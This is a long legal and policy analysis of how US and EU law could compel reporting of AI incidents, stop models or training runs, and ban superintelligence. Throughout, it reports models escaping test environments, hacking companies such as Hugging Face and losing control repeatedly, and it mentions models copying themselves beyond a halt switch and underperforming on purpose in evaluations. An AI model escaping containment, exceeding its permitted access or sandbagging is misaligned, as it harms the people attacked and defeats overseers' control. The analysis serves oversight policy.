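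Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported the Meta case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Intrusion alone isn't enough for the fourth category, so these incidents would not be reportable either unless the companies' logs contain evidence of an attempt to mislead the developer and a court accepts that catastrophic risk increased. Mission Local concluded that SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic and Meta cases, or an earlier one in May in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website.

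### The EU's duty to report serious incidents

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
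- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition is much broader than the American one. One serious injury is enough, and property damage does not have to reach $1 billion. The third result could include a breach of data-protection law, so an AI agent that stole personal data might cause a serious incident without injuring anyone. But the definition still depends on harm, so a model that escaped and did nothing else would not clearly meet it.

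The Code of Practice adds deadlines for the companies that sign it. The time runs from when the company knows, or has good reason to suspect, that its model played a part:

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
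| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

The company must update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. It has to describe the chain of events, analyse the root cause and mention any related pattern of near misses. An official could learn far more from these reports than from the short and plain statement California requires.

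The five-day category is the closest of these rules to early warning, because stolen weights can be reportable before anyone has misused them. However, a company that hasn't signed the EU code could argue that a theft with no further consequences isn't a serious incident under the Act itself. If a company had learned on 16 July that its model had attacked another firm, and the incident was reportable everywhere, its report would have been due on 19 July in New York (had that law been in force), 21 July under the EU code and 31 July in California.

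EU law is less clear about models that are not yet on the market. Under a recital to the Act, providers should report when the "development or use" of a model causes a serious incident, and the code covers the model's entire life cycle. However, Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI would say that it intended its test to stay in a closed environment.

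How the Act applies to the Hugging Face breach depends largely on which models were available in the EU, and the Commission has declined to say which were. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale there, the Commission would probably treat the version OpenAI tested as the same model, because it groups versions built on one pre-training run. The Act might not have covered the more capable unreleased model. Bastians and Herbosch consider this breach reportable, but their warning about future incidents would probably apply to an attack carried out entirely by a new, unreleased model.

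### Proposed repairs and their costs

Arnold and Llerena would require reports about events that surprise the developer, reveal advanced abilities in high-risk fields such as biology and hacking, or expose a failure of safety or security. Loss of control or deception would be enough to trigger a report, but neither would be necessary. Under this rule, the OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents would all have been reportable regardless of what the models intended.

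California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a report within 72 hours of any incident that increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways a user had not requested. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face breach. Wiener also wrote SB 53, and he told KQED in July that he still considered that law strong. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026).

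Arnold and Llerena think access to information about unreleased models may be even more important. Developers are the first to use their most capable models, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. If those models speed up the developers' own research, the gap between what developers know and what the government knows will grow.

A fixed list of incidents would soon be out of date, so Arnold and Llerena also want agencies to have rule-making power. New York's office already has some, since the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act lets it consider additional reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. The office could use this power to ask how the company detected the incident, how long it took to regain control and when it plans to restart the tests. It might also be able to require reports on near misses, although a developer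 could object that the legislature chose to leave near misses out when it defined reportable incidents.

More reports would require money and attention. OpenAI's 80 losses of control suggest that a broad rule would produce hundreds of reports a year across the industry, far fewer than the aviation system handles. But an AI report may take an expert days to understand, and an office with few experts could miss an important report among dozens about harmless failures. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies send a short notice at first and a fuller report once they have dealt with the incident, and leave routine matters to periodic reports.

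A more serious worry is that broad reporting would discourage companies from looking for problems. California's lawsuit cites OpenAI's admission of 80 losses of control as evidence against the company, which gives other companies a reason not to look. Aviation deals with this by protecting people who report. The US regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but not for crimes or deliberate violations.

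Arnold and Llerena propose something similar for AI. Companies could anonymise and combine their reports, but would have to meet minimum requirements for risk assessments so that they couldn't avoid the duty to report by not looking for risks. Anonymous reports would help researchers spot trends, but would be of little use to an authority that had to stop a particular model, because it would not know whose model it was.

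Reports also need to reach governments that can use them. A state emergency office is unlikely to have the expertise or authority to handle a threat to national security, so Arnold and Llerena want states to share more with the federal government. Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and EU member states exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries under confidentiality agreements. Such an agreement with the United States could let each side warn the other about an escaped model. An international halt would require China to join as well, and companies would then worry much more about their trade secrets.

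### A trigger for automatic action

Even after a perfect report, the recipient must decide what to do, and the developer can continue in the meantime. A halt would add a trigger, a rule that makes certain events have automatic consequences. For example, if an American nuclear reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut it down, notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and get the commission's permission before restarting it.

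An AI law could require a developer whose model gains unauthorised internet access to suspend all use of the model, including internal use, and report the incident within 24 hours. The developer could resume use only after an authority had accepted its explanation and repairs. Engineers can usually tell from network records whether a model reached the internet, so nobody would first have to decide whether the model was deceptive or how much catastrophic risk had increased.

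Such a rule might have prevented the Hugging Face breach by requiring OpenAI to suspend the models as soon as it recognised the first escape. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the breach that its agents had escaped. If it missed them, the rule would have failed, because a suspension depends on somebody noticing the escape. Victims such as Hugging Face would therefore need a way to trigger a suspension, and an authority would need its own access to the developer's monitoring records.

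An automatic suspension would also give companies more reason not to report incidents. If each of OpenAI's 80 losses of control had led to a separate one-week suspension, the company would have lost about a year and a half of work on the models involved. A maximum penalty of $1 million for failing to report would be trivial by comparison. An automatic suspension rule would therefore need much higher penalties for concealment. It would probably work best if it covered only a few clear events, alongside a broader duty to report near misses, which would have no automatic consequence.

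## Powers to stop a model or a training run

A duty to suspend a dangerous model works only if an authority can enforce it against a developer that refuses. The authority might want to end the model's sale, switch it off for existing customers, forbid the developer to use it internally, or halt a training run. Halt plans depend most on the power to stop internal use and training, but current laws mostly deal with sales and customers.

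| Authority | Sale | Use by customers | Internal use | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Can request a restriction or withdrawal, backed by fines | Can request a recall, backed by fines | Disputed | Probably no power before the model is in use or on the market |
| China's internet regulator | Can hold back the filing | Can order the company to suspend the service | No power in the filing rules | No power in the filing rules |
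| US Commerce Department | Can forbid supply to foreigners | Can forbid supply to foreigners | Could restrict access for foreign staff | No express power |
| US Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general | Need a court order or a settlement | Need a court order or a settlement | The same, but with a weaker case | The same, but with the weakest case |

The Commerce Department's export controls have had the fastest effect so far. In June, they led Anthropic to disable two models for all customers, but they did not stop the company from training new ones.

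### The European Commission's powers

Only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, as the law firm Orrick (2024) explains. A national regulator that discovered a dangerous model would have to ask the Commission's AI Office to act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Office can also receive complaints about a provider.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to take four steps:

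1. It can request a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
2. It can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, if the documents are insufficient or it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The provider has to give access, and the AI Office may bring in independent experts to run the tests.
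3. It can request measures under Article 93, including a recall.
4. It can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The reason may be a breach of the Act, a misleading answer, a refusal to give access or a failure to carry out a requested measure.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission make three kinds of request to a model's provider. The Commission may ask the provider to meet its basic duties, such as keeping documentation. It may ask for measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU. It may also ask the provider to restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. For AI systems, the Act uses "withdrawal" for keeping a product from new customers and "recall" for taking it back from existing customers or disabling it, and the same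 meanings presumably apply to models. A recall would work well for a model that runs on its developer's servers, but not for one whose weights thousands of people have downloaded.

Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission asks for risk reduction, but it does not mention one for a recall. On a literal reading, the Commission could request a recall based on documents alone, as long as the recall was "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect good evidence.

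Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* describes this as a power to order corrective measures, but Article 93 provides only for requests. In practice the difference is fairly small, because the Commission can fine a company that ignores a request. A company with a turnover of €40 billion would risk a fine of up to €1.2 billion. A company that expected to earn €5 billion from the model might prefer to pay, though it would then be in open conflict with the regulator of one of its largest markets. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to 30% of it.

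Speed is a bigger problem. EU competition law lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases before it finishes investigating, but Article 93 contains no similar power. Providers also have procedural rights, which come from the EU's product safety rules, according to a recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. Unless the matter is too urgent, those rules normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts against it, which is enough time to train a new frontier model on a large cluster.

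Article 93 also allows a negotiated solution, in which the AI Office starts a "structured dialogue" with a provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. This might give the Commission more influence over internal work than its formal powers do. In a competition case about the diamond producer Alrosa, the EU's Court of Justice accepted in 2010 that companies may offer commitments that go beyond what the Commission could impose on them. If judges took the same view of the AI Act, a developer could make a binding commitment to test its models only on computers without internet access, or to suspend a training run after a model escaped. The developer would have to volunteer this, probably to avoid a harsher measure.

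### The research exemptions

Two exemptions in Article 2 of the AI Act determine whether the Commission can use these powers on an unreleased model. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and this exemption can last as long as the model exists. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development until the model or system goes on the market or into service.

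Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, examines whether a company's own use of a model ends the Article 2(8) exemption. He calls this an open question but finds the arguments for applying the Act fairly strong. The most persuasive one goes as follows:

1. A model can do little on its own, so a developer that wants it to write code or run experiments connects it to tools, data and computers. The result is an AI system.
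2. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use in the EU.
3. Under recital 97, a model counts as being on the market once its provider has built it into its own system and put that system into service.
4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply from then on, even if no customer ever uses the model.

The main counterargument rests on the same recital's exception for purely internal use. A developer could argue that its research assistant falls under that exception, and the Commission could answer that research on the next commercial model is essential to a product. Recitals help judges interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so neither side can rely on recital 97 alone.

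Another argument rests on the Act's purpose. Pistillo points out that if the Act covered narrow systems that companies use internally but exempted their general-purpose models, the more dangerous technology would have the lighter rules. The exempt period can also be long. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it to the public in 2023.

The research exemption in Article 2(6) is probably narrower than it looks. Recital 25 excludes "product-oriented" research from it, but the Act never defines scientific or product-oriented research. Pistillo suggests borrowing the distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research uses less than one tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions, while product research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant. By analogy, training a small model to deceive in order to study deception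 would be scientific, and work on making training more efficient would be product-oriented. Pistillo admits that the analogy has limits. Pure science can also be done on an enormous scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider, and a discovery made out of curiosity may become the basis of the next commercial model.

### A model that causes harm during a test

Suppose a US company tests how well a new model can hack. The model breaks out of the closed test environment and disables the booking system of a hospital in Lyon. Whether the Commission can act depends mainly on what the company had done with the model before the test:

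| Before the test | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Nobody had used the model for anything but tests | Article 2(8) probably exempts the company |
| Engineers in the company's Dublin office used it to write code | On Pistillo's reading, the Act applies |
| Only engineers in California used it | The Act probably does not apply, unless staff in the EU used what it produced |
| The company sold another version from the same pre-training run in the EU | The Commission would probably treat both as one model and apply the Act |
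| The company built it only to study deception | Article 2(6) may exempt it, although the escape suggests that conditions were not controlled |

The table omits the damage to the hospital because it makes little difference to the exemptions. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that the test became this kind when the model reached the internet. But the Act uses that term for deliberate trials outside a laboratory, so an accidental escape fits it poorly.

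Even if the Act applied, Article 93 would be awkward to use. The company could comply with a withdrawal request without doing anything, since it was not selling the model. The Commission would instead have to request risk reduction, after an evaluation, and argue that this can include suspending tests or internal use. The wording does not rule that out, but no court has considered it. A halt would need a power that applies from the start of the training run, so that regulators would not first have to establish who had used the model and in which office.

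### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and Anthropic's test incidents, both from the summer of 2026, resemble this example. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that month that the first such requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, as well as external evaluation and monitoring.

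The Commission has not opened formal proceedings against either company. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could do so in December or January. A spokesperson said on 4 December that the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. It also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations.

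The companies' best argument is that both incidents happened during testing, which Article 2(8) exempts. Lawyers raised this objection as soon as the requests became known. OpenAI's position may be stronger than Anthropic's. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report, which says that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the breach. Both companies might add that the Commission had no power to fine anyone until 2 August, after the Hugging Face breach.

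However, people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Both companies sell systemic-risk models in the EU, and their duties under Article 55 extend to risks from development. Andrš also warns companies not to assume that the Act doesn't apply to a model because it is kept internal.

The Commission's argument looks strong for models that share a pre-training run with a product on sale, but much weaker for a separate research model that no one in the EU had used. If the companies won on separate research models, developers would have a reason to do their riskiest work on such models and keep their European staff away from them. A win for the Commission would establish that the Act covers models still inside the laboratory, though it would most likely lead first to a fine or a set of commitments.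 Five months after the Hugging Face breach, the Commission has not told either company to stop anything.

### SB 1047 and the power California left out

California came close to requiring an off switch for AI models in 2024, when SB 1047 passed both chambers of the legislature. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the bill would have required developers to write safety protocols before training began and to be able to shut their models down. It would also have banned the release or use of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a state Board of Frontier Models. The bill's definition of a full shutdown included stopping training as well as every copy of the model under the developer's control.

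However, the developer would have controlled the shutdown mechanism. If the developer refused to use it, the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, but no official could have ordered a shutdown on their own authority.

Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Newsom that the concerns behind SB 1047 were hypothetical. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, although he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. After the Hugging Face breach, Mission Local asked some of those involved about the veto. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have advanced state AI policy by about two years. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had both signed the letter, said they did not regret opposing the bill, and Khanna wants federal regulation instead.

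It is hard to know whether the bill would have prevented the breach. OpenAI could presumably have switched off its own test in July, so requiring an off switch would have changed little. The bill's audits and safety protocols might have helped more if they had led someone to notice the escape and shut down the test.

SB 53 doesn't require developers to build a shutdown switch. An Assembly committee proposed that developers at least disclose whether they could shut down a model in a critical incident, but the final law doesn't include this among the ten matters a safety framework must cover. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both rely on civil penalties instead, and a developer can keep training and using the model while a lawsuit is pending.

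### Court orders under general law

A US court doesn't need an AI law to stop a company. The general laws that California cites in its lawsuit against OpenAI let a judge issue an injunction or order a defendant to end a public nuisance. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or so, and anyone who disobeys it risks punishment for contempt of court. In theory, a court can therefore act faster than the Commission.

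The state would have difficulty proving that a court should stop a training run. A judge considering a preliminary injunction usually asks whether the plaintiff is likely to win and whether refusing the order would do more harm than granting it. The state would have a reasonable case against a model that was already attacking hospitals. If it wanted to stop a training run because the finished model might be uncontrollable, it would have no victim or past damage to show, and its experts would disagree with the company's. The company could argue that the order would idle chips costing billions of dollars. A licensing law would put the burden of proof on the company instead.

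Courts are much more willing to stop an expensive project if a statute clearly forbids it. In 1978 the US Supreme Court stopped the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee because it would have destroyed the habitat of a small endangered fish, the snail darter. The Court found that Congress had given endangered species priority in the Endangered Species Act, so it did not weigh the fish against the money already spent. No US law sets a similar priority for training runs.

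### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is also investigating the incidents. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has said that the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

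The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including by asking a federal court for an injunction. A practice is deceptive if, for example, a company promises safeguards it does not have. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. A carelessly run test that exposes people's personal data might be unfair. A training run that has not yet affected any consumer probably would not be, unless the agency could show that injury was likely.

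The FTC has made a company delete models it had already trained, which is more drastic than a pause. The agency accused the photo app Everalbum of misleading users about facial recognition, and in a 2021 settlement the company agreed to delete the algorithms it had developed with users' photos. However, a frontier developer with far more money would be more likely to fight than to settle. The remedy was also based on how Everalbum had obtained its data, so the FTC would need to connect a developer's deception to the model it wanted to stop.

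### California's recommendations of November 2026

On 18 September 2026 Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, directing state agencies to speed up implementation of the two new auditing laws and to propose rules on mandatory verification, auditors who work inside companies, kill switches and incident reporting. According to Moses, the criteria for recognising auditors are due on 1 May 2027, eight months before the deadline in SB 813.

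The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it after consulting the emergency office and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who works on AI alignment and legal design, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. A press release, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), summarises the main proposals:

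- The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, which would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

These proposals go further towards a halt than any US state law in force. The cap could apply to internal research, which no state can currently limit, and it would let an authority say no before anything had gone wrong. Much would depend on how the law defined recursive self-improvement, which the press release describes as a model designing its successor "without human input". If a statute used those words, a company could keep one engineer to approve the AI's designs and argue that the cap did not apply. A workable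 cap would need to limit something an inspector can measure, such as the amount of computing that AI agents may use for research on new models without human review.

A court would also want to know what counts as an emergency, who may declare one and how soon a company can challenge a shutdown order. Many of the computers that run Californian companies' models are in other states. California could still give its order to a company's managers in San Francisco, but a developer with no presence in the state might dispute California's authority.

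The report's proposals are recommendations and do not bind developers. The legislature would have to pass a bill and the governor sign it. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the decision will fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. A bill with an urgency clause could apply immediately, but it would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber, or 54 of 80 votes in the Assembly and 27 of 40 in the Senate. Moses mentions the state budget, an executive order and emergency powers as other possible routes. He expects some version of the shutdown power to pass, although AI companies tend to oppose such government powers over their models. He also expects federal resistance to binding safety requirements, since a US Department of Justice task force already targets California's AI laws.

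### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has twice paused some of its own work. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The second pause was broader and closer to what a halt would require, since it covered training as well as tests and came after an escape rather than a disaster.

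OpenAI described its new controls in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The cluster of 100,000 H100s would perform about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in that time, less than the MIRI draft would let anyone use without asking. The system may be less useful in pre-training because a model then learns mainly from existing text and does not have to produce output.

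The pauses show that at least one leading developer could stop training for 11 days and then resume. This weakens one possible objection to a stop power, that frontier training is too complex to interrupt. The pauses are weaker evidence about cost, since a long halt would be far more expensive and rivals could continue while one company paused.

OpenAI decided when each pause began, what it covered and when it ended. It had detected irregular activity in May but did not announce a pause until August. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supported SB 1047, told Mission Local that the company seemed to have "continued business as usual" despite the warning signs. Under current law, an official who noticed such signs could ask OpenAI to stop the training run or could start a legal case, but probably could not order the run to end that day.

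The same halt system could carry out an official order if a law allowed one. The regulator would need a contact at the company who was required to act at any hour, access to records showing whether the jobs had stopped, and a plan for copies outside the company's control. A central switch stops only the jobs connected to it, so a model that had copied itself to a rented server would keep running until somebody found the server.

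## Prohibited practices as a model for banning superintelligence

A prohibition settles in advance what an official with a stop power would have to judge case by case, possibly within hours. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act already lists forbidden AI practices, and legislators added two more in 2026, so it is a natural model for a superintelligence ban.

### How Article 5 works

The eight original items have applied since 2 February 2025. *Recital 28* of the Act justifies them as practices that contradict EU values such as human dignity, freedom and equality. They include, as the European Commission lists them:

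- certain manipulative practices, and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities;
- certain kinds of social scoring;
- predicting crimes by profiling alone;
- scraping the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases;
- recognising emotions at work or in education;
- using biometric data to infer traits such as political opinions or sexual orientation;
- real-time facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places.

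For most prohibited practices, the Act forbids placing a system on the EU market, putting it into service, or using it. Putting into service includes a company's first use of its own system in the EU. For police identification, the Act forbids only the use.

Some of the prohibitions have exceptions. An employer may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons. The prohibition on real-time identification by police is partly a licensing system, because police may use it for purposes such as finding an abducted person or preventing a terrorist attack, but normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority first.

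Article 5 also applies to every system regardless of when it came onto the market, without the extra time that older general-purpose models get.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to INNOQ's *Article 99*. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €2.8 billion. For small and medium-sized companies, however, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. Under EU law, a company with fewer than 250 staff and a turnover of no more than €50 million belongs to this group, whatever its assets. A laboratory with 200 staff, €5 billion from investors and no sales could therefore face a maximum fine of zero, unless its ties to a larger company disqualified it.

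Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that a year after the prohibitions took effect, no authority had announced any action to enforce them, and that responsibility for enforcement was spread across many national bodies.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, had given the AI Office new powers by the time wider enforcement of the Act began in August 2026. With some exceptions, the Office alone now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems within a very large online platform. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. They can also order a company to correct a breach and impose daily penalties until it does. The penalties can reach 5% of average daily turnover, or about €5.5 million a day for the company with €40 billion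 in annual turnover. These powers are stronger than the Commission's power to request measures for general-purpose models, but they apply only to systems that someone sells or uses, so they do not cover a model still in training.

### The annual review

*Article 112* of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to assess once a year whether the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 needs changing. The Commission can extend the list of high-risk uses itself, but only Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can amend Article 5.

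The first review, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), set two conditions for a new prohibition. An unlisted new or emerging practice must undermine EU values or fundamental rights, and other EU laws must not fully cover it.

Most member states told the Commission that they saw no need to change the list of prohibited practices, mainly because they had little experience with it. One suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware that could damage critical infrastructure, but the Commission thought that other laws probably covered the risk and promised to monitor it. A public consultation drew 547 responses, and slightly more than 10% asked for additional prohibitions. The Commission also reviewed 3,791 incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025, and set aside those that presented only hypothetical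 risks.

### The nudification ban

"Nudification" apps use AI to create realistic naked or sexual images of real people. According to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026), they became a political issue when Elon Musk's chatbot Grok caused global outrage by producing such images without the subjects' consent. MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) reported that 57 members of the European Parliament, from the centre-right to the far left, asked the Commission for a ban.

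The Commission had already proposed the Omnibus, a bill to simplify the AI Act and postpone some of its other duties. The ban was not in that proposal. As Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains, the Council and Parliament each added a version in March 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* gives most of the later dates:

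| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Omnibus without the ban |
| 15 January 2026 | The 57 members of Parliament call for a ban |
| 13 March | The Council agrees its position, which includes a ban |
| 26 March | Parliament adopts its position, which also includes one |
| 7 May | Parliament and Council reach a provisional agreement |
| 16 June | Parliament approves the final text |
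| 29 June | The Council adopts it |
| 27 July | The regulation enters into force |
| 2 December | The ban applies |

The ban began to apply 264 days after the Council's first text. Adoption took 108 days, and companies had the remaining 156 to prepare. This is very fast for EU legislation. The AI Act itself took more than three years from proposal to adoption.

Several circumstances helped. A suitable bill was already before Parliament, and the institutions wanted to finish it before 2 August, when the duties it postponed would otherwise have taken effect. The victims were easy to identify, and hardly anyone defended the apps. Parliament approved the whole package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as Brussels Signal's *European Parliament backs ban on AI sexual abuse images* (2026) reported. A superintelligence ban would face opposition from some of the world's richest companies and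 would probably need its own bill.

Even this pace is slow compared with AI development. In 264 days, the cluster of 100,000 H100 chips from the earlier examples could perform about 2.3 × 10^27 operations, enough to train more than 20 frontier models.

The annual review played little part in the ban. The Commission published it on 20 May, noting a potential gap concerning these systems that Parliament and the Council had agreed to fill 13 days earlier. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital-rights groups, objects that legislators sidestepped the review and its consultation of affected communities. It also calls parts of the ban too broad and raises concerns about the effects on sex workers, health information and security testing. Legally, though, Parliament and the Council may amend the list whether or not a review recommends it, so campaigners for a halt would not have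 to persuade the Commission's reviewers first.

### A ban with a safety exception

The Omnibus added one item on intimate images made without consent and another on child sexual abuse material. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, called the first an outright ban on nudification apps in the European Parliament's *AI Act*. That is accurate for an app designed for the purpose. For other systems, the ban on sale applies only if two further conditions are met:

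1. The forbidden images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without significant technical changes to the system.
2. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards, such as filtered training data, refusals or checks on its output.

A general image generator that could produce such pictures therefore stays legal if its safeguards match the state of the art and sufficiently reduce the likelihood of abuse. The user breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material.

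This works for images because developers know how to block most of them, and a failure harms a limited number of people. The same wording would make a superintelligence ban ineffective. A company could legally build superintelligence as long as its safeguards were as good as anyone else's, even though the case for a halt is that nobody's safeguards are good enough.

### From sale to development

A halt also has to forbid development, which comes before sale or use. According to a recital to the European Union's regulation, the new ban should not prevent providers from developing the technical capability to generate images. An EU company may therefore train a nudification model and break Article 5 only when it sells or uses the finished system in the EU. EDRi points out that EU companies can also develop forbidden systems and export them.

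A ban on sale can still discourage development, because few people will invest in a product they can't sell. This should work fairly well against nudification apps. It would be less effective against superintelligence, because its developer could profit without selling it, by having it design better chips or trade on financial markets. The developer might do this outside the EU, and even inside the EU it wouldn't violate the ban until the system was ready to use.

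The REACH chemicals regulation allows the EU to restrict the manufacture of a dangerous substance as well as its sale and use. A superintelligence ban could treat training the way REACH treats manufacture. It would also have to override the AI Act's exemptions for research and for testing before release, which could otherwise cover the whole training run.

### A harm that has not happened

The Commission's decision to set aside hypothetical incidents makes sense for a list of proven abuses. Applying the same approach strictly to superintelligence would delay a ban until after the event it is meant to prevent.

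The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits the reproductive cloning of human beings, although nobody is known to have cloned one, so the EU has a precedent for banning something in advance. However, cloning a person takes a deliberate effort, while an AI developer could create superintelligence unintentionally by improving an existing model.

A company could challenge a superintelligence ban as a disproportionate restriction on its business and on research. EU courts allow legislators to act before scientists have proved that a danger exists. In 2002, the EU's lower court used this reasoning to uphold a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, but it also said that a purely hypothetical risk is not enough. As some evidence of the risk, supporters of a halt could point to a 2023 survey, cited by Scher and colleagues, in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance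 of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperforms humans on all tasks. The escapes of summer 2026 are stronger evidence that developers can lose control, though not that such a loss could destroy humanity. A court would probably give legislators considerable latitude because the possible harm is so large and irreversible.

### Recognising a superintelligence

The hardest problem is defining the forbidden system so that developers can tell in advance whether a project is legal and regulators can prove a breach. Proposals use four kinds of definition.

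ControlAI would ban AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, and the Sanders-Casar bill covers systems that beat humans in most domains or tasks. Under the bill, a model tested in 20 domains is a superintelligence if it beats human experts in 11 of them. But if those 11 include algebra, geometry and statistics, and the regulator counts these three as one domain, mathematics, the model wins only 9 of 18 and is legal. The result also depends on whether the model is compared with average adults or leading experts, and a capable model might do badly on purpose.

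ControlAI proposes that a safety board, advised by scientists, define the thresholds and capabilities. The board could decide which tests count, but the developer would still learn the result only after training. Scher and colleagues do not rely on this definition for enforcement. Their agreement aims to stop progress earlier, before anyone creates human-level AI that could automate AI research.

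**Named capabilities.** Legislators could instead list dangerous abilities, as ControlAI does when it proposes to ban AI that improves or develops other AI. Such a ban could cover a coding assistant that fixes one error in the software used to train the next model, or a program that removes duplicates from the training data. ControlAI's proposal is aimed particularly at AI systems that humans did not write directly, and its board could presumably exempt trivial help. But EU law requires an offence to be clearly defined before anyone can be punished for it, so the board would have to publish its limits in advance.

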